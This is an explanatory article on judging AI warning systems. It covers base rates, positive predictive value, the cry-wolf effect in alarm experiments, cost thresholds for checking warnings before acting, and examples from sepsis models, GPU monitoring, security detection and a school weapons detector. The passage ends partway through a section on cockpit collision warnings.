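# Checking AI warnings by independent inspection before acting on them

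## What an AI warning is and how often warnings are true

An AI warning is any output of an AI system that signals that a fault, threat or other anomaly is present or coming. These systems monitor more data than people could read, such as the temperatures of thousands of processors or every login at a company, and show a small part of it to an operator. The operator is the person or team that receives the warning and has to decide what to do, such as a technician, a security analyst or a nurse.

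The Chinese internet company ByteDance runs a program named Falcon that monitors power draw, temperature and error counts in the graphics processors (GPUs) behind its AI services and warns when one looks likely to fail. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* that after a warning, the company moves the work off the suspect machine, then runs diagnostics and stress tests on it. In one month, on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, Falcon raised 50 warnings, and engineers confirmed 40 of them.

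In network security, intruders often search a company's directory of users and machines to find out where to go next. The security firm CrowdStrike trained a model to spot such searches. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) includes a sample warning that someone used the credentials of a user called allen, from a computer called kali, for an unusual directory search. That person might be an intruder or allen. To check, the analyst can read the logs and look at what else the account and the machine have been doing.

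The Epic Sepsis Model gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so the software warns staff when a score passes a level the hospital chose. By August 2025 the second version was running in 731 US hospitals, according to its maker, Epic Systems.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, list three ways an operator can respond to a warning: comply with it, ignore it, or cross-check it against other data before deciding. Cross-checking is not always possible. A pilot who gets an icing warning in flight, for example, may have no other data to compare it with. When a check is possible, it takes time, and whether to spend that time depends first on how likely the warning is to be true.

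### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Four quantities describe a warning system, and people often confuse them. The hit rate is the share of real events for which the system warns (called sensitivity in medicine and recall in machine learning). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases for which it warns. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases in which the event occurs. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of warnings that are true (called precision in machine learning).

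The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger a warning. It causes the most trouble because it sounds like the share of warnings that are false. If harmless cases vastly outnumber real events, a system with a false alarm rate of 1% can still produce warnings that are nearly all false.

Most systems compute a score and issue a warning when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but also flags more harmless cases, and raising it reduces both. If the threshold is so low that the system warns about everything, the hit rate and false alarm rate are both 100%, and if it is so high that the system never warns, both are zero. Between these extremes, changing the threshold trades misses (real events that draw no warning) against false alarms. Only a better detector or better data can reduce both at once.

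CrowdStrike lets its customers make this choice. The low setting catches as many malicious searches as it can while keeping false alarms under one a day per customer on average, and the medium setting halves that limit. The high setting minimizes false alarms while still catching at least 30% of malicious searches, so the model may miss up to 70%.

Falcon, for example, has a threshold and a persistence rule, which filters out single spikes by allowing a warning only if enough of a GPU's most recent scores were high. When Sun and colleagues removed the rule for one type of memory fault, the hit rate rose from 42% to 69%, but the PPV fell from 61% to 29%. Those percentages fit a test with 26 real faults, in which case removing the rule would have increased the faults found from 11 to 18 and the false alarms from 7 to 44. Whether finding seven more faults justifies 37 more wasted inspections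 depends on what a missed fault and an inspection each cost.

ByteDance chose the strict option for live use, which is how it got 40 confirmed warnings out of 50. Outsiders cannot tell how many faults Falcon missed as a result, because PPV does not measure missed faults and the company keeps its total number of failures confidential.

### From the base rate to the PPV

The PPV follows from the other three quantities. Suppose a system watches N cases, with base rate b, hit rate h and false alarm rate f. There are N × b real events, and the system warns about N × b × h of them. There are N × (1 − b) harmless cases, and it warns about N × (1 − b) × f of those. Divide the true warnings by all the warnings, and N cancels:

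PPV = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule applied to warnings. When events are rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so a warning is more likely true than false only if the false alarm rate is smaller than roughly the base rate times the hit rate. This is demanding for an event that occurs once in 100,000 cases, because the false alarm rate must be below about 1 in 100,000 even if the system catches every event.

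*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows how severe the base-rate problem can be, using a hypothetical small computer site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. The site's machines write about a million audit records a day, each a log entry for something a user or program did. If the site suffers two intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, then 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

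If the site's detector never misses an intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, its PPV is 0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.99998 × 0.00001), or about 67%. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the PPV drops to about 2%.

If every ten records are counted as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. At the lower false alarm rate, the security officer gets two true warnings and about one false one each day. At the higher rate, the officer gets the same two true warnings and 100 false ones.

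Missing some intrusions lowers the PPV much less than false alarms do. With a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, Axelsson gets a PPV of about 58%, nine points below that of a detector that catches every intrusion at the same false alarm rate. He concluded that false alarms limit intrusion detection far more than the ability to recognise an attack does. Several of the detectors whose published results he compared had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for his imagined site.

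He admitted that the two intrusions a day were a guess, and his model groups all kinds of intrusion together. But the argument has held up. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes all the later research on excessive security alerts as a response to it. Log volumes have also grown greatly. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes a company whose logs often reach 250 billion events a day. At that volume, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per event would produce 2.5 million false alarms daily. After several stages of filtering and merging, one of the company's detections sends its analysts a ticket about every two days.

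Measurements from a working security centre look worse than Axelsson's 2%. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied four years of network alerts at a supercomputing centre in Illinois, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. About 0.01% had any connection to a successful attack. Hand-written rules produced these alerts, and the centre keeps much of its network open to outside researchers, so the figure does not apply to a bank with a modern AI detector. It does show how low PPV can be at a professionally run centre.

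### Why "accuracy" tells an operator so little

Vendors and researchers often quote accuracy, the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly. Accuracy combines cases where the system gave a warning with cases where it didn't, so when events are rare, the figure depends mostly on the cases without a warning.

Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test. The test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 9,999 also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being sick.

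In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the Epic model silently over 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. The model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without, so its accuracy was about 87%, compared with 96.7% for a program that never warned anyone.

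A high accuracy can also come from a test set in which the event is common. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports 96% accuracy and a PPV of 88.9% for a model that predicts when jet engines need maintenance. In the test, 25 engines needed maintenance and about 75 did not, based on the published error rates. The model caught 24 of the 25 and raised three false alarms. With the same hit rate and false alarm rate in a fleet where one engine in 1,000 needs maintenance, accuracy would stay at 96% but the PPV would fall to about 2%.

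### One detector, many PPVs

A detector's PPV therefore depends on where it is used, so a buyer cannot learn it from the product specifications alone. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical defence against fraudulent calls and messages that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of honest interactions through. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified, but if 0.1% are attacks, only 8.3% are. Raising that to about 47% would require cutting false alarms to a tenth of their previous rate.

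In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold that gave a 60% hit rate so that they could compare the other results across systems.

| Health system | Base rate of sepsis | Hit rate | False alarm rate | PPV |
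|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 60% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 60% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 60% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 60% | 4% | 20% |

The model separated septic from other patients best at MetroHealth, where its false alarm rate was a third of Oregon's. MetroHealth's warnings were still true less often than Oregon's, because sepsis was much rarer there. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, and the hit and false alarm rates had stayed the same, about 51% of MetroHealth's warnings would have been true.

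Hit and false alarm rates change when a detector is used on other patients, so that last calculation is slightly too simple. In the Boston data, sepsis occurred in 0.7% of stays among patients under 34, and the PPV was 23%. Among patients over 69, sepsis was ten times as common, which should have raised the PPV, but it was only 14% because the false alarm rate rose from under 1% to 32%.

Language models that look for intrusions in computer logs have a similar problem. In *HIDBench* (2026), their average precision was 84% on one set of test data and 24% on its newer counterpart. Operators therefore have to count true and false warnings on site, as Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to do. Putting the local base rate into the formula and relying on the vendor's figures for the rest is not enough.

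A count of how often a warning is true can also go out of date. Boeing developed a warning for a cooling-air valve on the 737 MAX whose seal tended to tear. According to Sindewald, Latini and Rice in *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, the supplier then modified the valve and failures became much rarer. Boeing now considers the warning obsolete on modified valves and is switching it off for airlines that report making the change.

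A PPV also depends on what counts as a true warning. At the Illinois centre, 27% of alerts pointed to real attacks that failed. If those count as true, the PPV is thousands of times higher than 0.01%. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched what it was meant to match but the activity had a legitimate explanation. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) has the most extreme example, an intrusion detector whose precision for the same alarms is 94% under one research group's labels and below 0.1% under another's. Sepsis also has several competing definitions, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that precision varied substantially among them.

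PPV also depends on what is counted. Tuttle and colleagues found a PPV of 14.5% for the Boston hospitals as a whole when counting by hospital stay, or about six false warnings for each true one. When counting by individual prediction, which is closer to what a nurse would experience, the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false warnings for each true one.

High PPVs also occur outside ByteDance. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that 80.1% of the system's threat alerts were true, based on 1,088 alerts graded by customers. A high base rate probably explains some of this result. The system looks for missed threats in incidents already under investigation, where an attack is far more likely than in a random sample of the logs.

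### A low PPV is no reason to ignore warnings

An operator can't safely ignore warnings even if only 2% of them are true, though people who live with many false alarms tend to start ignoring them. In Axelsson's example, a randomly chosen event has a 2 in 100,000 chance of being an intrusion, while an event with a warning attached has a chance of about 2 in 100, which is roughly a thousand times higher. Both of the day's intrusions are among those 102 warnings, so an officer who discards them all will miss both.

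The rare true warning can matter a great deal. Wong and colleagues found that about 10% of patients with sepsis died in hospital across four health systems, compared with 0.4% of other patients. Yang and colleagues recall that in the data breach at the US retailer Target, security tools raised alerts before the attack, but the security team did not heed them.

*Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) reports on a security company's search for people who abuse its own product. Over five months of live use, investigators reviewed 173 warnings from a new model and found 23 real cases. That is a PPV of 13%, which is low but better than the 3.7% of the company's existing rules. The rules' high-priority queue had missed 19 of the 23 cases.

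## How people respond to warnings they can or cannot check

People who have experienced many false alarms respond more slowly to later warnings, or stop responding. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Two laboratory studies from 1995 measured it, and Manzey and colleagues built on both. Getty, Swets and colleagues found that people mostly responded at once when at least 39% of warnings were true, and became slow when only 25% were. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested conditions in which 25%, 50% and 75% of warnings were true, and most participants ignored more warnings as that share fell.

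A detector with fewer false alarms would reduce the cry-wolf effect, but a low base rate often makes such a detector unachievable. Manzey and colleagues tested another remedy, letting people check the warnings, in four experiments with 256 students in total. The cry-wolf effect nearly vanished when participants could look at the evidence behind a warning, but it came back when they were busy.

### The simulated plant

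Each participant ran a simulated chemical plant from a computer screen and had at least two jobs at once. One was to work out in their head how much of a chemical to order, and another was quality control. As each container of finished product passed a control station, an automatic system showed a green light if the product seemed fine and a red light, the alarm, if it seemed faulty. The participant then had five seconds to send the container back for rework or let it through.

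In every condition, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and raised a false alarm on 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how often containers were faulty, from 5% to 81%, which produced PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Each participant worked with one of these five PPVs. Participants first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw a table of the system's true record, so they knew how far to trust it.

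Participants earned two points for each correct quality decision, lost two for each wrong one and earned 1.5 for each correct order. Part of their pay depended on their points. They lost the same number of points for letting a faulty container through as for reworking a good one.

### Without a check

In the first experiment, 56 students had no information except the warning light. Of the 21 whose alarms had a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are correct) of 70% or 90%, 16 complied with nearly every alarm. Of the 35 with PPVs of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some and ignored the rest, and three complied with nearly all of them.

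Extreme responding means complying with almost every alarm or ignoring almost every one. Probability matching means responding to roughly the share of alarms that are true, for example 30% of alarms when 30% are true. Bliss and his co-authors found that most people used probability matching and only about 10% used extreme responding.

Matching may feel like a fair compromise, but it is a bad bet. Suppose a share p of alarms is true and a person who cannot tell them apart responds to a share q of them. The share of correct decisions is then

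p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

People make the most correct decisions by ignoring every alarm when fewer than half are true, and by responding to every alarm when more than half are true. At a PPV of 30%, ignoring every alarm gives 70% correct decisions, while responding to 30% of them gives 58%. Participants in that group who responded to only some alarms responded to 47% of them, which works out to about 51% correct, barely better than chance. Manzey and colleagues suspect that these people were reluctant to ignore all the alarms.

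Under the rules of the experiment, the 16 people who ignored nearly every alarm chose well, and they had more time for arithmetic. But they also let almost every faulty container through, which would be dangerous in a real plant, where a missed fault can do far more harm than a needless repair. For such places, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots already must for collision warnings. Where no check exists and most alarms are true, the researchers would automate the response, since people comply with nearly every alarm anyway.

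### With an eight-second check

In the second experiment, 80 other students could check the warnings. To do so, they opened a menu, picked the container and, after two seconds, saw a heat image that showed whether the product was faulty. The image was always right. The whole check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do arithmetic.

The researchers expected participants to check most often at a positive predictive value (PPV) of 50%, where an alarm leaves the most doubt, and rarely at 10% or 90%. This held at 90%, where direct compliance was the most common response. But at 10%, participants kept checking almost every alarm, even though nine in ten checks turned up nothing. Nobody ignored as many as 90% of alarms. Of the 32 people with PPVs of 10% or 30%, only two ignored more than half of them in the second part of the session.

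Participants decided correctly on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 10%, but on only 87% at a PPV of 90%. The group with the less reliable alarms did better because they checked them. The group at a PPV of 90% would have been right slightly more often, 90% of the time, if they had complied with every alarm. Since a check always gave the right answer, they must have let some true alarms pass.

Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour at low PPVs over-checking, because it took time from the other job. Participants with PPVs of 50% or less completed about 61 orders in each half of the session, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. By a rough calculation, checking at a PPV of 10% probably lost more points than it gained. The system raised about 42 alarms per 100 containers, of which four were true. Someone who ignored them all would make four wrong decisions, which checking could correct for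 a gain of 16 points, but the 14 lost orders were worth 21 points. At a PPV of 50%, someone who either followed every alarm or ignored every alarm would make about 26 wrong decisions, so checking gained far more points than it lost.

People whose warnings had a PPV of 90% mostly accepted a one-in-ten chance of reworking a good container, but those whose warnings had a PPV of 10% would not accept the same chance of missing a faulty one, although the penalty was the same. The story about a chemical plant may have made misses seem worse than the points implied. Or people may find it easier to forgive themselves for a mistake made by following a machine than for one made by ignoring it.

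There is some evidence that people's responses depend on what they believe the task is. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, showed 72 students a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. A computer gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Participants gained ten points for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, and they could give up two points to see the picture again for three seconds. Some believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and others believed they were sorting tissue into two types with a decision aid. The pictures and payments were the same for both groups.

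The "cancer" group double-checked more often, though the difference came mainly from people whose computer was prone to false alarms. Overall, participants double-checked more often when the computer found no target than when it found one. People seem to check when they fear missing a target, and a few words in how the task is described can change how strong that fear is.

### A slower check and a busier operator

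In their third experiment, Manzey and colleagues made the check harder by having 60 students inspect both the temperature and the pressure of a container, which took about 14 seconds. The students checked slightly less often than the people in the second experiment, but the pattern was the same. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had a third job, which was to exchange the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Adding this job changed behaviour far more than the longer check had. At a PPV of 10%, participants ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90% of them. At a PPV of 70%, participants complied with most alarms without checking.

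| Experiment | Students | Check | Usual response at PPV 10% | At 30% and 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | None | Ignore | Divided | Comply | Comply |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Check | Check | Check | Comply |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Check | Check | Check | Comply |
| 4 | 60 | Available, with a third job | Ignore | Check | Comply | Comply |

At the extremes, busy people with a perfect check available behaved much like people who had none. An employer who provides a good way to check warnings but no time to use it may gain little. The participants' behaviour was partly sensible, since the calculation above suggests that checking at a PPV of 10% was not worthwhile even with two jobs. But they still checked more at a PPV of 30% than at 70%, although the chance of a wrong guess is the same at both, so they still feared misses.

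The exact percentages will not apply to a hospital or a security centre. All the participants were students, and even at their rarest, faults appeared in one container in 20, far more often than intrusions occur in Axelsson's example. Nobody had to keep checking for months without finding a fault. Manzey and colleagues concede that the equal penalties may have encouraged people to ignore alarms, and that complying took little effort, only a few clicks. Their check also removed all doubt, which inspecting computer logs rarely does. The effect of workload is easier to believe, because Bliss and Dunn had already found in 2000 that busier people ignore more alarms when many are false.

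### Relying on silence

When a system gives no warning, operators usually get on with something else. Taking no action because the system is silent is called reliance, and taking the action a warning calls for is called compliance. An operator can do one without the other. Someone who ignores every alarm may still trust the system completely when it is silent, and be right to if its threshold for warning is low, because it will then miss fewer problems.

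Joachim Meyer, who drew this distinction, proposed that false alarms reduce compliance while misses reduce reliance. The plant experiments fit that idea. In the first, every participant left the green lights alone in groups where at least 86% of them were correct, however many alarms were false. In the group where only 41% of green lights were correct, two out of ten people treated nearly all the green lights as alarms.

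People became more suspicious of green lights when they could check them. In the second experiment, participants checked almost no green lights when 98% were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. Under the heavier workload of the fourth experiment, the same drop in accuracy raised checks only to about 9%. Some other studies, such as one by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in 2007, found that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. Manzey and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they had not designed their experiments to look for it.

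People who rely too much on an automated system become complacent, meaning they monitor it less closely than it requires. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when available evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning, or to act on a false warning. In a 2010 research review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears mostly when several tasks compete for attention. Experts, including clinicians, are also susceptible, and practice or instructions alone do not eliminate either problem.

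In *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey used eye-tracking to see where people direct their attention. In a flight simulation, 65 engineering students kept a cursor on target, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges for faults. Most had an alarm that monitored the gauges but missed between one and five of every 16 faults, depending on the group. A control group had no alarm.

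Students with more dependable alarms spent less time looking at the gauges. When the alarm missed one fault in 16, they caught about 51% of the missed faults themselves, compared with 75% when it missed five in 16. The researchers could not rule out chance for that difference. The lower figure did little harm because there were so few missed faults to catch. Together, the alarm and the students caught about 97% of all faults with the best alarm and 92% with the worst. By the last ten minutes, the groups with alarms no longer differed significantly.

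Students with the worst alarm also ended up looking at the gauges about as much as people with no alarm, so it saved them no attention. Onnasch and colleagues estimate that an alarm stops saving attention when its detection rate drops to somewhere between 69% and 75% of faults. They also cite Wickens and Dixon's analysis of 22 earlier studies, which found that people did worse with an automated aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%.

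Complying at once with an alarm that is true nine times in ten can be a reasonable bet, especially for someone with other work to do, so an unchecked response is not always automation bias. It is more worrying when an operator follows a warning despite contrary evidence on the screen. The plant experiments provide little evidence about that case, because they measured whether people looked at the heat image, not whether they believed it, and everyone who opened it saw an unambiguous answer.

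### Warnings with degrees of certainty

Most warning systems have only two states, warning and silence. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm system, which adds at least one state in between so that the operator can see whether an event is probable or merely possible. This helps somewhat against the cry-wolf effect when no check is available, because the operator can ignore the weaker signals and still respond to the stronger ones.

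In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested three alarm designs on 44 students in a similar simulated plant. The students could not check the warnings. Each system flagged 68 of 100 containers, and 43% of the flagged containers were faulty. The systems differed only in how they coloured the flags.

| System | Signal | Containers flagged | PPV | Average number of responses |
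|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three states | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three states | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four states | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four states | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four states | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Participants responded to every red signal in the systems with more than two states, but to few of the yellow ones. Applying the positive predictive values to these counts gives about 22 needless repairs with two states, ten with three and nine with four. Misses fell much less. By the same calculation, participants let through about 13, 12 and nine of the faulty containers that the systems had flagged, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in these misses.

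The colours may not have caused the four-state result. Participants treated yellow almost like green, so they may have responded as if there were only two states. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that a two-state system with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

Graded alarms may also help only when people cannot check them. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, combined graded alarms with a check and found no advantage over two-state alarms when they made the check more demanding. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots steer with a joystick while a display warned them of aircraft on course to pass too close. The display also showed the aircraft, so the pilots could judge the danger for themselves. Adding a middle level of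 warning brought no overall benefit. In the first of two experiments, it sped up responses when steering was easy and slowed them when steering was hard.

These small studies suggest that graded warnings help most when the operator has nothing else to consult. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the warning threshold, pilots complied less with the warnings but steered better, probably because they could rely on the absence of a warning. The researchers concluded that a system that raises too many false alarms can be better than one that misses too much.

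### A school that switched off its detector

Organisations can get rid of an alarm, whereas participants in a laboratory can only ignore it. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that Hempfield Area High School had shut down a system named Wi-AI after it repeatedly mistook everyday objects, such as binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, for weapons. CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, makes the system. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns typical of a concealed gun.

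The school had installed the sensors at five doorways in December 2025. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) reported that laboratory tests had shown 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate, according to CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith. Smith also warned that a real school might contain things that were not in the system's training. Very few students bring guns to school, so almost every warning would be false even if the system matched its laboratory results. If 1,000 students come in each morning and the system judges each of them once, a 4% false positive rate means about 40 false alarms a morning. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said the system's accuracy was "not near 95%".

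Checking those warnings would have been hard. Under the plan described in CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security*, a camera would photograph the person and the system would notify administrators and school police, who could then investigate. But a photograph cannot show a gun inside a backpack, so a proper check would have meant stopping and searching a student. The superintendent of Chartiers Valley, another district in the trial, had seen the same problem with metal detectors elsewhere. According to Reese, he described 1,000 students arriving within 20 to 25 minutes, with some kind of search each time a detector goes off. The staff, like the students in the fourth plant experiment, could have checked the warnings but would have had little time to do so.

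CurvePoint describes Hempfield as a test site rather than a working installation, and blames "environmental challenges" for the poor results. The district will get its money back. It also had other protection, including OpenGate walk-through detectors and software that looks for visible guns on camera footage. Seven weeks before the news about Wi-AI, WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reported that the district was buying more OpenGate detectors, for all five of its elementary schools, at a cost of $121,000. Although Hempfield had given up on Wi-AI, Holtzman said the district was open to testing CurvePoint's technology again.

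## When a check is worth its cost and delay

A check costs time and money, and a real fault can get worse while it runs. A simple cost model shows when checking is still the best choice. It uses five numbers:

- p, the probability that the warning is true
- F, the cost of acting when nothing is wrong
- M, the loss from ignoring a real event
- K, the cost of a check
- D, the extra loss if the event is real and the operator checks before acting

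The PPV measured on site gives a first estimate of p. A warning with a high score should have a higher p than one that barely passed the threshold. The model assigns zero loss to both correct decisions, which are acting at once on a real event and doing nothing about a false alarm.

An operator who acts on every warning loses F each time one is false, which averages (1 − p) × F per warning. Ignoring every warning loses p × M on average. A check that is always right costs K every time, plus D when the event is real, so its average cost is K + p × D. Checking is therefore better than ignoring if

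p > K / (M − D)

and better than acting at once if

p < (F − K) / (F + D)

Suppose a needless repair costs 10, a missed fault costs 100, and a check costs 1, plus 5 in extra damage during the check if the fault is real. Checking is then worthwhile when the probability that the fault is real is between 1/95, or about 1%, and 9/15, or 60%.

| Probability that the warning is true | Cost of ignoring | Cost of checking | Cost of acting at once | Best choice |
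|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | Ignore |
| 2% | 2 | 1.1 | 9.8 | Check |
| 10% | 10 | 1.5 | 9 | Check |
| 30% | 30 | 2.5 | 7 | Check |
| 50% | 50 | 3.5 | 5 | Check |
| 80% | 80 | 5 | 2 | Act |

The range is wide because the check costs little compared with either mistake. At these costs, even a warning that is false 49 times out of 50 is worth checking. The upper limit does not depend on M, which is often the hardest number to estimate, so an operator with a dependable check can work out when to skip it without estimating the cost of a missed event.

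The model comes from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a suspected disease. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two. Pauker and Kassirer also account for the risk that the test itself harms the patient, which here would be part of K.

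If no check existed, the operator in the example should act whenever p is above F / (F + M), which is 10/110, or about 9%. A check is worth most at that point, because ignoring the warning and acting on it both cost about 9 there. After allowing for the delay, the operator should be willing to pay up to 8.6 for the check. At a p of 50%, where the doubt is greatest, a check is worth at most 2.5. Manzey and colleagues expected their students to check most at 50%, which was a sound expectation only because their experiment penalised both mistakes equally.

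Engineers who monitor bridges and other structures use the same reasoning. *A decision framework for selecting information-transfer strategies in population-based SHM* (2023) defines the value of information as the price someone would pay to learn an uncertain state before deciding. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) turns this into a rule to inspect whenever the value of perfect information exceeds the cost of the inspection. Engineers then use the inspection's findings to retrain the monitoring software, so an inspection can be worth somewhat more than it saves in the immediate decision.

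### Checks that make mistakes

Few checks are always right. Suppose a check confirms a share s of real events but also a share r of false alarms, and the operator does whatever the result suggests. The average cost of checking becomes

K + p × (s × D + (1 − s) × M) + (1 − p) × r × F

With the same costs as before, the range in which checking is best shrinks quickly from both ends.

| Real events the check confirms | False alarms the check confirms | Checking is best when p is between |
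|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1% and 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 2% and 34% |
| 80% | 20% | 4% and 22% |
| 60% | 40% | 8% and 10% |

A check that is no better than a coin toss is never worth doing. Clearing a real event also does much more damage than confirming a false alarm. If the check's only error is to confirm 10% of false alarms, checking is still worthwhile when the warning has a 2% to 57% chance of being true. If its only error is to clear 10% of real events, the upper limit drops to 37%, because each wrongly cleared event costs the full 100. When a missed event is expensive and the warning is fairly likely to be true, an operator with a mediocre check does better to act without checking.

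A check can be fairly accurate and still be useless if no result would change the decision. A book from the National Academies Press gives the example of an exercise test for a disease. After an abnormal result, the patient has a 98% chance of having the disease, and after a normal result, the chance is still 76%. A doctor who would treat at 76% has no reason to order the test.

The formula treats a check's result as yes or no, but many checks produce a number or a grade. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that this simplification leads to too little testing, because the best cut-off for a test depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. In the example, at a p of 40%, acting at once costs 6, while the check that confirms 90% of real events and 10% of false alarms costs 7.4. But if the operator accepts weaker evidence as confirmation, the same check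 might confirm 98% of real events and 30% of false alarms. Checking would then cost about 5.6, making it the best choice.

### Provisional actions

While a check is under way, an operator can often limit the harm from delay with a provisional action, a step that takes little effort and can be reversed. ByteDance does this when it moves work off a suspect machine before running diagnostics. A security analyst can cut one computer off from the network, a plant operator can run a pump at lower load, and a nurse can take a patient's vital signs every half hour instead of every four hours.

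Such a step is worth adding to a check if it costs less than p times the reduction in D. For example, a step that costs 0.5 and cuts D from 5 to 1 is worth adding when p is above 12.5%, and it raises the point at which the operator should act without checking from 60% to 77%. If the step costs 3 instead, it is never worth adding, because acting without checking costs less at any p high enough to justify the step.

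Disruption that looks trivial for one warning adds up when most warnings are false. Axelsson's imagined site, with a few tens of workstations, would get 102 warnings a day at the higher of his two false alarm rates. If staff isolated a workstation after each warning, the average machine would lose its connection more than once a day.

Acting early on a warning can be a mistake even when the warning is certainly true. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) analyses a system that an intruder takes over in stages, with a perfect detector that always reveals the current stage. Responding at the intermediate stages is sometimes worse in the long run than only resetting the system from time to time, because every response adds to the running costs. A better detector would not remove this problem, since the model already assumes a perfect one. The model has just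 three states and three actions, so it cannot show how often responding early is worse in real networks.

### Collision warnings in the cockpit

When a check takes as long as the harm takes to happen, the loss from delay (D) approaches the loss from a missed event (M). In the running example, once the loss from delay is 89 or more out of 100, a check isn't worthwhile however likely the warning is to be true. The operator can then only act on the warning or ignore it, and if a missed event would be a catastrophe, acting is best even when most warnings are false.

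Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It is conventional software rather than AI, but pilots face the same decision about whether to check its warnings before acting on them. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will come closest. At cruising height, it issues a "traffic advisory" about 48 seconds before that moment. If the danger remains at 35 seconds, it issues a "resolution advisory" (RA), such as an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

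The FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises pilots in *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) not to start turning at a traffic advisory, even as a provisional action. The display shows the other aircraft's direction only roughly, and manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone can make the situation worse. Crews should look for the other aircraft and prepare for a resolution advisory.

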